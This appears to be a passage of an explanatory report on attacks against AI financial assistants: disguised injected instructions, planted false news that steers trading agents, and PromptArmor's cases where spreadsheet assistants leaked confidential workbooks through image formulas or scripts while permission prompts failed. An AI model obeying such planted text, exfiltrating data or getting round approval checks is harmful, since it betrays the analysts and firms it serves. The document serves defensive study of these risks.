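In the other published pair, an agent reviews a supplier's invoice. It rejected the fixed template, but when SAVOR presented the same command as routing information for the review, the agent marked the invoice for expedited review and finished its work. The user had asked it to record routing information, so the planted step looked like part of the job. Hou and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the mechanism and do not estimate how often it accounts for success. They pool their main results over all ten agents, so there is no separate rate for the financial analyst.

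Strategies learned against one defence also worked against the other. Under the obey-only-the-user instruction, SAVOR succeeded in 72.5% of Agent Security Bench cases with strategies learned against the markers, and in 76.0% with strategies learned against the instruction itself. On OpenClaw-IPI, the figures were 68.3% and 83.3%. Each attack text cost less than a hundredth of a cent to generate, excluding preparation.

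Several features of the study favour the attacker. SAVOR has the user's exact request, the agent's role and the description of the tool the attack is meant to trigger. Someone posting about a shipping company would have to guess what the analyst will ask, although most questions about a share are fairly predictable. All three target models are small and inexpensive, and the study covers only defences written into the prompt. Agent Security Bench's forced tool also raises that benchmark's rates in the table, but not the OpenClaw-IPI rates.

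A dashboard operator may face an attacker who gets only one attempt but has practised beforehand, since anyone can subscribe to a commercial assistant and test attacks on a private copy of a dashboard. The prompt defences in the study would be poor protection against such an attacker.

### How well newer models resist

Success rates are much lower in tests of the strongest models. Vaughan (2026), in *Agent Data Injection*, cites a July study by Choi and colleagues in which embedded instructions succeeded between 0.0% and 0.7% of the time on modern agent systems. The study mainly examined attacks that pass off false data as genuine, and those attacks remained a threat.

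*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* comes closest to testing a dashboard, because its financial tasks include portfolio reviews and trades. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 97.1% of ordinary tasks and carried out 0.6% of indirect attacks. GPT-5.2 completed 97.7% of the tasks but carried out 40.4% of the attacks. Its attack rate also differed by 14.2 percentage points between agent frameworks, the software that connects a model to its tools. An operator therefore can't assume that a capable model will resist attacks, or that a result from one product will hold in another.

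Willison (2026), in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, reports one of the most favourable tests, which Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The test covered two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, in the versions available on July 17, 2026, and used 72 indirect injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in Claude Code's "auto mode", in which software decides whether an action can proceed without the user's approval.

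The 720 attempts across 72 scenarios work out to ten per scenario. Anthropic's description suggests that the scenarios were prepared in advance and that no attacker revised the text after each failure. If all 720 attempts were independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. Repeated attempts at one scenario are probably not independent, and counting each scenario only once raises that limit to about 4%. The result also depends partly on auto mode, which can block a dangerous command but would not stop a misleading dashboard recommendation, because that involves no command.

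Willison wanted more independent confirmation and doubted that auto mode could stop an attack disguised as a normal software setup step. Later in August, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) described an attack by the security researcher Johann Rehberger that got past auto mode by hiding harmful code in a file that looked routine. Rehberger estimated its success rate at 80% from a small number of runs.

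Willison (2026) reported in June that participants in a public challenge had sent about 6,000 emails to a single assistant running Claude Opus 4.6, trying to make it reveal a secret, and nobody had succeeded. Participants could change their approach from one email to the next. However, the assistant had explicit rules against revealing the secret or acting on commands in emails, while a dashboard assistant has to let outside text influence its answer.

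*Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a larger contest that gave attackers more freedom. Over three weeks, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models and could revise their attacks. An attempt counted only if the agent did what the attacker wanted and also hid this from the user. This condition fits dashboards well because the analyst sees only the final answer. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%.

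AI developers' own figures are hard to compare, because VentureBeat found that no two of four leading developers reported their injection tests in the same way in spring 2026. Anthropic gave the highest figure, 31.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 in a web browser before safeguards took effect, but the other three published nothing comparable. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red, a model it rewarded for finding successful attacks. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, one technique worked more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. These percentages come from OpenAI's own test environments, and a model trained against an automated attacker may still be weak against methods the attacker never found.

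Companies that sell AI security report much worse results. Cohen and Simon Segal (2026), of the company Alice, tested eight leading models in 147 workplace scenarios, and every frontier model failed in most of them. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* includes a task in which an agent analyses a bond portfolio and recommends a trading strategy, and the company reports successful attacks on models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon. These companies benefit from alarming numbers, as developers do from reassuring ones. Their scenarios are also long and complicated, which gives an attacker more places to disguise an instruction as part of the work.

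The evidence suggests that crude embedded instructions now rarely work on the most resistant models. They may also rarely work on some trading systems, since instruction-style attacks on one trading agent succeeded only 14% of the time. Carefully disguised instructions remain a serious risk for dashboards that run on cheaper models.

### Why a low rate does not stop a persistent attacker

The success rate of a single attempt is a poor measure of the risk from an attacker who can keep trying. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from the security company Gray Swan, which used only very strong attacks. At least one attack succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, at least one in a hundred would have succeeded about 99% of the time, so some cases must be much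 harder to break than others. An attacker needs only one success and can move on from the hard cases.

An attacker also loses little when an attempt on a dashboard fails. If the assistant ignores a planted post, the analyst may never learn it was there, and the attacker can publish another the next day. One post can reach every dashboard whose query returns it, so it may give the attacker hundreds of attempts at different users. The model's answers also vary from run to run, so a post that fails for one analyst may work for another who asks almost the same question.

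A model that withstands thousands of injection attempts may have faced only a few different attacks. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that a large collection of attacks may contain the same one repeated many times, and that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. A model could resist 10,000 variations on an override phrase and still follow a planted note that reads like a vendor's guidance on its data.

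## False information that contains no instruction

Suppose the planted post in the analyst's social media panel contains no instruction, only a false report that a port authority has detained three of the shipping company's vessels. The assistant could ignore every embedded instruction in its context and still recommend selling, because the analyst wants advice that accounts for the news. Training a model to put its user's requests above other people's doesn't help here, because the post contains no request. The assistant would have to work out that the claim is false, and the post's wording may give no clue.

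People fall for false reports too. On April 23, 2013, the Syrian Electronic Army took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP) and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, lost an estimated $136 billion. The drop took three minutes according to Wang and Saxena, and 60 seconds according to *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2022). Prices recovered within minutes, once traders learned that the post was a hoax. The hackers had needed a famous news agency's account, and Wang and Saxena wanted to know how far an attacker could get with an ordinary account if the reader is a language model that trades.

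### Two meanings of "prompt injection"

Researchers disagree on whether a false report counts as prompt injection. In the narrow usage, the attacker has to plant an instruction. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) defines prompt injection as the insertion of malicious instructions into an otherwise harmless prompt. In *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025), an attack succeeds only if the model treats the injected text as an instruction to follow, not as data to process. By that test, an assistant that recommends selling because of the invented detention has not suffered a prompt injection, since it treated the post as data, as it should.

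The broad usage of "prompt injection" covers any planted text that steers the model, including false reports. *SoK* (2026) points toward this usage by classifying "instruction manipulation", in which the attack works through the instruction itself, as one family of attacks. There would be little reason to separate this family if every prompt injection worked that way.

*TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) uses "prompt injection" in another sense, to mean rewriting a trading agent's own prompt, which someone who can only post on social media cannot do.

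A vendor may report that its assistant resisted 99% of prompt injections. If the test contained only embedded instructions, that figure does not measure how often false news would mislead the assistant.

The boundary between false information and instructions is also blurred in practice. One of the five kinds of false information that Wang and Saxena tested consists of some favourable facts and a request to consider only those. The request is an instruction, but it would not look out of place in a broker's newsletter.

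### The experiment with a single-call trading agent

Wang and Saxena wrote a trading agent in about 130 lines of Python around one call to GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model. For each decision, the program fills a prompt with a stock's price, technical indicators (numbers calculated from past prices to show trend and momentum), the agent's cash and current position, and a block of news text. The prompt describes a trend-following trader. The model returns an action, a number of shares, and the prices at which to close the trade. More elaborate agents make many model calls and take minutes to decide, by which time a news item may have lost its value.

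The hypothetical attacker can only post publicly, does not know the agent's model or prompt, and cannot break into an established news outlet. The success rates apply to posts that the agent has already retrieved.

The main experiment used 15 US stocks, including Apple, Amazon and Exxon Mobil, and follow-up tests brought the total to about 10,000 decisions. The false information came in five types, each with five wordings.

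| Type | What the text contains | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fact poisoning | One dramatic event, such as the arrest of a chief executive | 79.1% |
| Structured-signal poisoning | An invented panel of technical indicators | 64.8% |
| Coordinated multi-source | The same conclusion, credited to several sources | 61.6% |
| Selective evidence | A few chosen facts, with a request to decide on those alone | 52.5% |
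| Sentiment narrative | A claim that opinion has turned, without any facts | 50.7% |

Success again means any changed decision. Each rate in the table averages the results for five wordings on 15 stocks:

ASR(type) = (1 ÷ 75) × Σ ASR(wording, stock)

Each row is based on 750 runs, ten for each of the 75 terms. The average over all five types is 62%, compared with 14% for instruction-style attacks on the same agent. The most effective of these, which claimed authority over the agent's role, reached 23%. The average for instruction-style attacks is 16% without the group that tried to misuse tools the agent did not have.

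Two checks suggest that counting any changed decision as a success did not inflate these figures by much. Wang and Saxena ran the agent 150 times with no attack, at the temperature used for the attacks, and the decision never changed. They also found that 95% of successful attacks changed the action itself, for instance from hold to sell, while the rest changed the order size by at least 67 shares.

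The gap between 62% and 14% is large, but it comes from comparing false news written for finance with fairly crude, general-purpose instructions. The SAVOR experiments showed how much better an instruction works when it looks like part of the task, and nobody tried such instructions on this agent. Results also varied widely by stock. Instruction-style attacks succeeded in more than half of the runs on Amazon and in none on Apple. False information succeeded in 34% of runs on Microsoft and 87% on Amazon, a wider spread than between the strongest and weakest types in the table. All of these runs used market data from a single trading day, so the ranking of stocks could differ on another day.

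### What the agent was about to do

Without the fake indicator panel, the agent would have held ten of the stocks and bought the other five that day. The panel changed the decision 91% of the time when the agent would otherwise hold, but only 12% of the time when it would otherwise buy. Wang and Saxena explain that a fake panel can create a trade where the agent had planned none, but cannot overturn a purchase that the real indicators already support.

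At least part of the 12% has a simpler explanation. The fake panel was bullish, meaning it pointed to a rising price. If an agent that had already decided to buy accepted the panel, it would still buy, and the formula would count the attack as failed. The low figure is therefore poor evidence that real indicators protect an agent from invented ones.

Fact poisoning succeeded 69% of the time when the agent would otherwise have held and 100% of the time when it would otherwise have bought. Bad news about a company is a reason to call off a purchase, so an agent that was going to buy changes its decision when it believes the report.

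The same scoring problem affects the comparison of good and bad news. In a second experiment, Wang and Saxena tested 22 kinds of event, from takeovers to inflation figures. False good news changed more decisions than false bad news in every matched pair. For example, an invented earnings success changed 71% of decisions, while an invented disappointment changed 22%. Most of these agents owned no shares and had no plan to buy any, so there was little they could do in response to bad news, even if they believed all of it.

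The study offers almost no evidence about the shipping analyst's situation, because the analyst already owns the shares. When Wang and Saxena gave the agent an existing holding, attacks succeeded 0% of the time, but only because the agent had decided to sell even without an attack.

Attacks also succeeded more often when the prompt asked for more aggressive trading. On five stocks, the success rate was 70% with an aggressive setting, 55% with a medium one and 28% with a conservative one. The conservative setting stopped every attack on the three stocks that the agent would otherwise have held. On the two that it would have bought, the rate was 70%, no better than under the medium setting. Telling a dashboard's model to be cautious might not bring a similar benefit, because this kind of caution only discourages new trades and does not make the model any better at judging a report.

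### Named sources, urgency and competing news

Two of the fact-poisoning texts, each about 30 words long, changed the decision on all 15 stocks in all ten runs. One was about the arrest of a chief executive, and the other was about a finance chief who had resigned after admitting to inflated revenue. Wang and Saxena then edited the arrest report piece by piece, keeping the claim itself the same. When they removed the mention of its source, the report never changed the decision, and removing the words that made it sound urgent had the same effect. Across the texts they edited, adding a hedge such as "unconfirmed" reduced success by 60% to 80%, and length made little difference.

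The test was small, with each text tried on one stock and each variant run five times. The fall from 100% to 0% comes from the arrest report alone. The result may not hold for other systems, since Wang and Saxena cite an earlier study of forecasting models in which the claimed publisher made no difference.

People can sensibly give more weight to a report that names its source if they can call the source and check. The trading agent could not check, so an attacker could give a false report the same weight by naming a source. Real breaking news also names sources and sounds urgent, so Wang and Saxena doubt that a filter can tell real reports from false ones by their text alone.

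The agent did check which company a report was about. Text that named a different company from the one the agent was considering changed only 7% of decisions, mostly where the two were in related businesses. An attacker therefore has to write a separate post for each stock, which a language model can do for less than a cent.

Wang and Saxena surrounded a false item with between 12 and 240 other headlines on three stocks, and the false item still changed the decision every time. But the extra headlines were general market commentary drawn from a pool of twelve, and none contradicted the false claim. A dashboard that also returned a denial from the shipping company, or tracking data showing its vessels at sea, would be much harder to attack, but that experiment has not been done.

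### Larger and newer models

Wang and Saxena repeated five of the attacks on GPT-4o, a larger model, and on GPT-5, which reasons at length before answering. The table gives success rates on five stocks with three runs each. The averages count fact poisoning twice because two of the five attacks used it.

| Type of false information | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact poisoning | 100% | 93% | 43% |
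| Sentiment narrative | 53% | 33% | 40% |
| Fake indicator panel | 20% | 0% | 60% |
| Several invented sources | 53% | 0% | 40% |
| Average | 65% | 44% | 45% |

The fake panel of indicators never worked on GPT-4o. Wang and Saxena attribute this to the real indicators in the same prompt, which contradicted the invented ones. Fact poisoning with a made-up arrest still worked 93% of the time, and nothing in the prompt contradicted the arrest. If their explanation is right, a better model can detect false information only when something else in its context contradicts it.

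GPT-5's results fit that explanation less well, since the fake panel changed 60% of its decisions. The arrest and resignation reports did not change its decisions on the two stocks it did not hold. It may have treated the reports as unreliable, or it may have treated them as true but had no shares to sell. On the three stocks it already held, the same reports changed between 33% and 100% of its decisions.

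This test is too small to rank the models. A single wording of the fake panel scored 20% on GPT-4o-mini here, while five wordings on 15 stocks averaged 65% in the main experiment. But the test shows that neither model size nor longer reasoning was enough to stop the attacks.

Models from other companies were vulnerable as well. With the false item placed among ordinary headlines, the 12 strongest event reports changed 46% of decisions by Claude Sonnet 4.6, 70% by GPT-4.1-mini and 72% by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. (Marking the item as suspect brought Claude's rate down to zero, so the way testers present an attack can decide the result.)

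All these models are older than the strongest ones available in December 2026, and some were small and cheap when they were new, so these rates are not estimates for current systems. Newer models are much better at refusing embedded instructions, but they may not be much better at rejecting false information. A model can learn to refuse a stranger's instruction because it can recognise one in the text, but it needs outside information to recognise that an arrest was invented, and the agent in these tests had no way to look for any.

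A dashboard assistant can often check information against other sources by querying other widgets or searching the web. In Zscaler's test of a fake DeBank site, no model accepted the fake when it could compare it with the genuine site. A search helps only if the assistant runs it before answering and someone has already reported the truth, which may not have happened in the first minutes after a false report.

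### Who gains and who loses

An attacker gains little from changing a decision without controlling its direction. In the experiment with 22 kinds of event, 543 attacks succeeded, and 87% of these produced exactly the trade the attacker intended. Most of the others made the agent cancel a planned purchase after bad news, which also serves the attacker. Only nine moved the decision in the wrong direction for the attacker. Vague claims about market mood produced the intended trade in only about half of their successful attacks.

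Export-control rumours were the most effective, at 87%. Reports of regulatory or legal action averaged 67%, and claims about mood averaged 26%. The most effective false claims in this test were also among the easiest to disprove, because a reader could quickly check a regulator's decision on its website.

Wang and Saxena ran a backtest, a replay of the agent's strategy on past prices, to see what such trades would cost. It covered six stocks over two months, and the agent had $10,000 of its own and could borrow another $10,000. A single false report made little difference, with an average gain of $30 from good news and $125 from bad news. They then repeated the attack throughout the period.

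| Repeated attack | Average effect on the account | Range across six stocks | Average change in maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| False good news | +$1,309 | −$698 to +$4,904 | +7.9 percentage points |
| False bad news | −$309 | −$799 to +$353 | −4.1 percentage points |

The victims of false good news mostly made money, because the attack pushed them into shares that happened to rise. One stock, the chipmaker Micron, accounts for most of the average gain. An investor could therefore follow false reports for two months, end up richer and never suspect anything. The extra risk shows up only in the maximum drawdown, which is the largest fall from an account's peak value.

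The attacker gets none of this money unless somebody trades ahead of the victims or against them, which takes capital and a brokerage account. The post does make the victims' orders predictable. Each false report of good news led the agent to take positions worth about $16,000, roughly 80% of what it could spend. If a thousand agents with similar accounts read the same feed and reacted alike, they would place about $16 million in orders in the same direction. The backtest did not model how those orders would move the price, and Wang and Saxena do not know how many agents share a feed. Agents would also not all react alike, since the results varied so much between models.

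The attack texts were fixed in advance, so an attacker who adapted them to the agent might succeed more often. But the agent may have been easier to mislead than a more capable one, because it had to choose an action from one prompt and could not ask a question, look anything up or advise waiting for confirmation.

### Small edits to genuine news

False reports can be subtle. Before language models were used for trading, Xie and colleagues attacked three stock-prediction models that took in tweets along with prices. They reposted a real tweet with a single word replaced by a near-synonym. In one case, changing "filled" to "exercised" in a tweet about the mining company BHP turned a predicted rise into a predicted fall. Depending on the model and method, 12% to 20% of attempts changed the prediction, compared with 5% to 12% for random replacements. In a simulation of about two years, an investor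 who started with $10,000 ended with roughly $4,300 instead of $7,500. A human reader would have found the edited tweet clumsy but no different in meaning, so the attack exploited a quirk of the models without deceiving anyone.

*AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) changes the meaning of a genuine article by altering one aspect of it, such as a revenue figure, the cause of an event, the period a number refers to or the company described. If a detector flags the result as suspicious, a second step rewrites it. The system keeps only versions that stay close to the original and that the detector rates as unlikely to be false.

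The system also learns which edits work. If an edit of type s has changed the agent's decision hₛ times, the chance of choosing it next is

P(s) = (1 + αhₛ) ÷ Σ(1 + αh)

The sum runs over all the available types, and α sets how strongly past success counts. This assumes that the attacker can see the agent's decisions. Liu and colleagues also let the attacker add text to the agent's own prompt, for example to make it overconfident or afraid of losses. Someone posting news could not do this.

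They tested the system on an agent trading Bitcoin over 60 days in the spring of 2023, with new false articles every day. Two of their results are easy to confuse:

- Of the items that the agent retrieved, 69% were false ones that the attacker had planted.
- Of the agent's decisions, 26.67% differed from those it made without the attack, which corresponds to 16 decisions out of 60.

*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of trading agents, describes the 69% as the share of fake items that reached the agent's decision. That differs from the exposure rate, which is the share of retrieved items that are false. If the agent retrieves ten items and seven are false, the exposure rate is 70%, no matter how many false articles the attacker planted.

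A competing method filled 73% of the retrieved items with false news but changed only 15% of decisions. Liu and colleagues' attack still changed 14 of 60 decisions (23.33%) without the additions to the agent's prompt. An attacker who could only publish articles and watch the trades could therefore have achieved most of the effect.

Liu and colleagues also tried giving the agent a summary of recent price history, including what had happened after similar periods in the past. The share of retrieved items that were false fell to 41.66%, and the share of decisions that changed fell to 18.33%. This is promising for dashboards, which usually already have price data, but it meant only five fewer changed decisions. Price history is also a weak check on an event that has supposedly just happened.

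The attack barely affected returns, which fell from 23.50% to 22.27%. Three competing attacks raised them, in one case to 52.73%. As in the backtest by Wang and Saxena, short-term profit is a poor measure of whether someone has interfered with the decisions.

### True numbers in a different presentation

An attacker may not even have to change a figure. *Market Signal Injection* (Lee and Park, 2026) studied language models that set a product's price in simulated markets with two or three sellers. The attacker is a rival who can influence how market information reaches the model, for example through a firm that supplies the data. Without adding any instruction, this rival could write a price of 1.47 as "147 cents", list the sellers in another order, or add a sentence about the state of the market.

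The added sentence had the largest effect. Lee and Park measured outcomes with an index based on the sellers' average profit:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

An index value of 0 means the sellers earn what they would under ordinary competition, 1 means they earn what they could as a single monopoly, and a negative value means they earn less than under competition. With two sellers, a remark that demand was weakening lowered the index from 0.61 to −1.88 for GPT-4o and from 0.72 to −0.41 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The remark was false because demand in the simulation was fixed, but every number around it was correct.

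Lee and Park tested whether any extra sentence would affect three smaller models by putting neutral sentences in the same position. None of the nine comparisons showed a statistically significant change, while the remark about demand had a significant effect on all three models. Wang and Saxena did not run this kind of control. Their unattacked runs rule out random variation, but not an effect from adding a block of text, whatever it says.

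Number formats and ordering had mixed effects. Writing prices in words lowered the index by 0.83 for GPT-4o-mini but hardly changed it for GPT-4o. Some format changes also altered how many decimal places the model received, so they were not purely cosmetic. Larger models were not reliably steadier. Among four sizes of the Qwen model, the second smallest reacted most to the remark about demand.

The size of these shifts does not transfer to investment advice, because setting a product's price is a different task from judging a share and the profits here depend on how a rival's model responds. The method of attack could still transfer. Vendors often put a line of commentary above a table, and a pessimistic line above accurate shipping figures might bias how the assistant interprets all of them. An analyst who checked the figures against another source would find no errors.

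### False prices from a compromised source

Numbers in the context are a defence only if they are true. Yan and colleagues tested the effect of false data on agents that each had $5,000 to trade about 100 large US stocks, in technology and other sectors, over one month of past data. In one experiment they falsified the news but not the prices. An agent that chose its own tools returned 7.81% without news, 11.59% with genuine news and 5.26% with fake news added. Access to news led this agent to take more risk, putting up to 80% of its money into a single stock, so it had more to lose when the news was false.

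A second agent, which followed a fixed sequence of steps, returned 5.83% when given the fake news and spread its money more widely. Yan and colleagues describe this as close to its normal performance. But in another of their experiments, the same type of agent returned only 0.91% without an attack, so it is hard to tell how the fake news affected it.

In another experiment, a compromised MCP server supplied false prices together with false social media posts. It worked normally until a chosen date, then reported that Microsoft had fallen by 61% and Apple by 60%. The agent treated the drop as a bargain and spent 78% of its cash on the two stocks. The next day the server reported prices near their true level, and the agent sold everything to secure a nonexistent profit. A day later it reasoned as if it still owned the Apple shares.

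This is one episode, and the attacker had to control a data source, which is far harder than posting a rumour. It still exposes a weakness in checking news against prices, because news and prices from the same provider can agree and both be false. A person reading a dashboard would notice Microsoft losing 61% in a day, but few would notice that a shipping dataset's cargo volumes were 6% too low.

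### An assistant that advises a person

Every experiment so far ended in a trade or a price. An assistant that writes for an analyst can instead report that a single unconfirmed post mentions a detention, say that the company has not commented, and leave the judgement to the analyst. It may not always do this, however. If it condenses the post into "the company's ships have been detained", the analyst won't see the signs of doubt that a careful reader would have noticed in the original.

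The closest evidence for this situation comes from Fin-Bias, a study by Ren and colleagues, which reported that models largely copy whatever analyst rating appears in a report, even a fake one. Dashboards commonly show such ratings, and a false one in a vendor's dataset could be a single word in a table, with no urgent language to arouse suspicion.

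## From a steered answer to bad advice, leaked data or a trade

A false analyst rating in the vendor's dataset causes damage only when a person or a program acts on the assistant's answer. If the assistant is read-only, the analyst decides whether to act and may notice that the advice looks odd. In tests, three assistants that edit spreadsheets sent a workbook's figures to an outside server. An assistant that moves money can make a payment before anyone has read the answer.

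*SoK* grades financial agents by how much they do without a person's approval. Level 0 agents only advise, while Level 3 agents run a portfolio without anyone overseeing individual transactions. A spreadsheet assistant makes no transactions, so it has no clear place on this scale, but it can still leak a company's unpublished revenue forecast.

### How a steered answer reaches the analyst

Planted text can reorder a list without changing its figures. If an analyst asks which of six shipping companies looks safest, an attacker needs only to move one from fourth place to first. The analyst will probably read more about the top two and drop the rest.

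An omitted risk is harder to notice. In the earlier example, a planted note in the vendor's dataset led the assistant to leave out cancelled contracts. Every sentence in the answer could be true, and every citation could lead to a genuine widget. Only an analyst who already knew about the cancellations would see that they were missing.

A false warning pushes the analyst to act quickly, perhaps to sell before a supposed trading halt or to log in again, as in the phishing message at bunq.

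A steered answer appears in the same panel and the same tone as the assistant's good answers, under the name of a product the firm chose. If an analyst pastes it into a memo, colleagues may not see where the claim came from.

### Whether people notice wrong financial advice

Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which an attacker steers a financial assistant and investors decide whether to believe it. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly compared AI with professional advisers or studied AI advisers on their own. Two experiments without an attacker give some idea of how investors might respond.

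For *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025), Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues recruited 64 people at a university and gave them investor profiles to act out. Each participant told an AI adviser about the investor's preferences, discussed four stocks with it and then ranked the stocks. The researchers compared these rankings with a financial expert's, using a correlation that is 1 for the same order, 0 for no relation and −1 for the reverse order.

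The correlation was 0.11 when the adviser knew nothing about the investor and 0.31 when it had notes on the investor's preferences. When the notes captured more than half of the preferences, the correlation was 0.48. Otherwise it was −0.23, which means participants tended to prefer the less suitable stocks. The cases with bad notes resemble an attack with false information, since the adviser worked from wrong facts in its context. But the bad notes did not occur at random. Some participants had confused basic terms such as "growth stock" and "value stock", and they might have ranked the stocks badly anyway.

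Participants barely distinguished the better adviser from the worse one. They rated their trust in the adviser's competence at 5.69 on a seven-point scale, with or without the notes. In a second comparison, they were more willing to use an extroverted adviser than a conscientious one, although their rankings matched the expert's less well after talking to the extroverted one (0.12 against 0.26). The advisers ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, and the participants had no money at stake. A professional analyst would know more about stocks, but might also have less time to question each answer.

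A larger experiment measured how far people move towards AI advice. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 South Korean employees with workplace pensions to divide a hypothetical balance among eleven products. Each participant then saw one of two AI recommendations, assigned at random, and could revise their choice. One recommendation was aggressive and the other conservative. On a scale where the conservative portfolio is 0 and the aggressive one is 1, the effect of the advice is

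pass-through = average final position (aggressive group) − average final position (conservative group)

About 37% of the difference between the recommendations carried over into people's final portfolios. About 81% of participants revised their choice. Of these, 95% moved towards the recommendation, on average by about half of the suggested change. Adding a short rationale made no detectable difference.

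As a rough illustration, if a clean assistant would recommend keeping the shipping company at 10% of the fund and a steered one recommends 2%, the same pass-through would leave the average analyst holding about 3 percentage points less (0.37 × 8). An attacker can therefore influence a decision even if a sceptical analyst follows only part of the advice.

The experiment took place in spring 2024. Neither recommendation was false, so it does not show how many people would reject a bad one. Some of the resistance also came from people who wrongly thought their first portfolio was clearly better than the AI's, and who directed less of their revision towards the advice. That kind of resistance would reduce the influence of good advice as well as bad.

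Evidence from real accounts is scarce. *AI Financial Advice* (2026) cites early data from an AI investment adviser whose clients acted on its recommendations. Clients who intervened more had worse returns for the risk they took, but intervening may not have caused the difference.

### When the cited source is the planted one

Citations are supposed to help users catch errors, but they can also make an answer more persuasive. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) tested this with a website that answered people's own questions with zero, one or five citations. Some were relevant, and others came at random from earlier queries. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. Those who checked the citations reported less trust.

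Many users never check the answers they get. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) cites an earlier study in which participants rarely clicked on source links. In the 2025 paper's own experiment, though, people relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources.

That benefit may not extend to a planted source. Checking a source reveals an error when the source contradicts the answer or fails to support it, but a false report about detained ships fully supports the assistant's claim. If the dashboard highlights the relevant sentence, the analyst can confirm in seconds that the assistant quoted it correctly, and may conclude from this that the sentence is true.

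Highlighting could still help by showing that the only source is an anonymous account, or by revealing a hidden instruction if the dashboard displays the text exactly as the model received it. It cannot help with an omitted risk, because the answer contains no sentence about that risk to attach a citation to. No experiment seems to have tested highlighting with a planted source, so these expectations rest on reasoning alone.

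### Spreadsheet assistants that sent data out

Between November 2025 and May 2026, PromptArmor reported three attacks on spreadsheet assistants. Each demonstration used a task that investment analysts do every day. A user working on a confidential financial model imported outside data, such as industry growth statistics, and that data contained hidden text.

The first target was Claude for Excel, Anthropic's spreadsheet assistant. PromptArmor's *CellShock* describes an attack from November 18, 2025, during the product's private test phase. The attacker used text in the same blue as its background to claim that the assistant could use an image generator through an ordinary spreadsheet formula. When the user asked for a chart comparing the company with its industry, Claude summarised the confidential figures and put them into the web address of an image. Excel then requested the image, and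 the attacker's server recorded the address, including the figures.

Claude showed a permission request first, but it was labelled "Add visualization" and mentioned only a change to a range of cells, so the user couldn't see the formula or the address. Excel's warning about outside connections did not appear either, because the user had created the workbook on the same computer. In some runs, Claude wrongly treated the slow-loading image as an error and replaced it with a normal chart, which removed the visible evidence.

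Anthropic added a red warning that shows the full formula when an insertion could contact an outside server. PromptArmor tested the public version on November 24 and found that the warning did not always appear and did not show invisible characters, which could still carry data. A new default model, Claude Opus 4.5, resisted much better, but the attack still worked on Sonnet 4.5, which remained available to users. In its documentation, as quoted in *Is Claude for Excel Safe?*, Anthropic tells users to open only trusted spreadsheets, which is difficult for an analyst whose job involves other people's data.

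Ramp, which sells expense-management software, had a similar weakness in its spreadsheet product. According to PromptArmor's *Ramp's Sheets AI Exfiltrates Financials*, white text in an imported dataset led the assistant to insert the same kind of image formula without asking the user. PromptArmor reported the problem on February 19, 2026 and followed up twice before Ramp replied on March 14. Ramp attributed the delay to a change in how it handled such reports. On March 16, it said it had resolved the issue that day. PromptArmor did not describe what Ramp had changed.

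PromptArmor's *ChatGPT for Google Sheets Exfiltrates Workbooks* describes an attack on the OpenAI extension, which had more than 185,000 downloads within a month of its launch. Hidden text in an imported sheet led ChatGPT to run a script from the attacker's server with the permissions the user had given the extension. The script copied a financial model, followed a link in it to a budgeting workbook, copied that too, and continued until it had taken 12 workbooks. It could also cover the ChatGPT sidebar with an imitation that recorded whatever the user typed.

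This worked even when the user had switched off "Apply edits automatically", which was meant to make the assistant wait for approval. Pressing the stop button did not stop a script that was already running.

PromptArmor told OpenAI about the attack on May 8, 2026, received only an automated reply and published its report on May 27. A member of OpenAI's security team who gave his name as Max then responded on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. He wrote that OpenAI had overlooked the report because of a gap in its process. He also wrote that the company had removed the model's ability to generate Apps Script, the language used to automate Google Sheets, which he expected to eliminate the risk. OpenAI was also reviewing similar features in its other products.

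PromptArmor sells a service that monitors the AI products its customers use, but the attacks are credible because all three vendors acted on them. PromptArmor's broader claims have less support. *AI in Excel and Google Sheets* describes a consistent pattern across Anthropic, Ramp, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, but documents attacks only on Claude for Excel and Ramp. None of the reports gives a success rate or identifies a customer who lost data.

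The approval steps failed because they did not cover what was dangerous. Claude's prompt covered the edit but did not show where the data would go, and ChatGPT's setting did not stop scripts. PromptArmor also describes an assistant that requires approval only once per session and makes later edits without it. For a dashboard assistant that can create widgets or call outside tools, a useful approval window would show the exact data leaving the firm and the address receiving it.

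### The Grok and Bankr transfer

On May 4, 2026, three billion DRB tokens left a cryptocurrency wallet linked to the X account of Grok, xAI's chatbot. The transfer is recorded on a public blockchain, so there is little doubt that it happened. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) values the tokens at $150,000 to $200,000, and John's *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok’s Wallet* gives $174,000.

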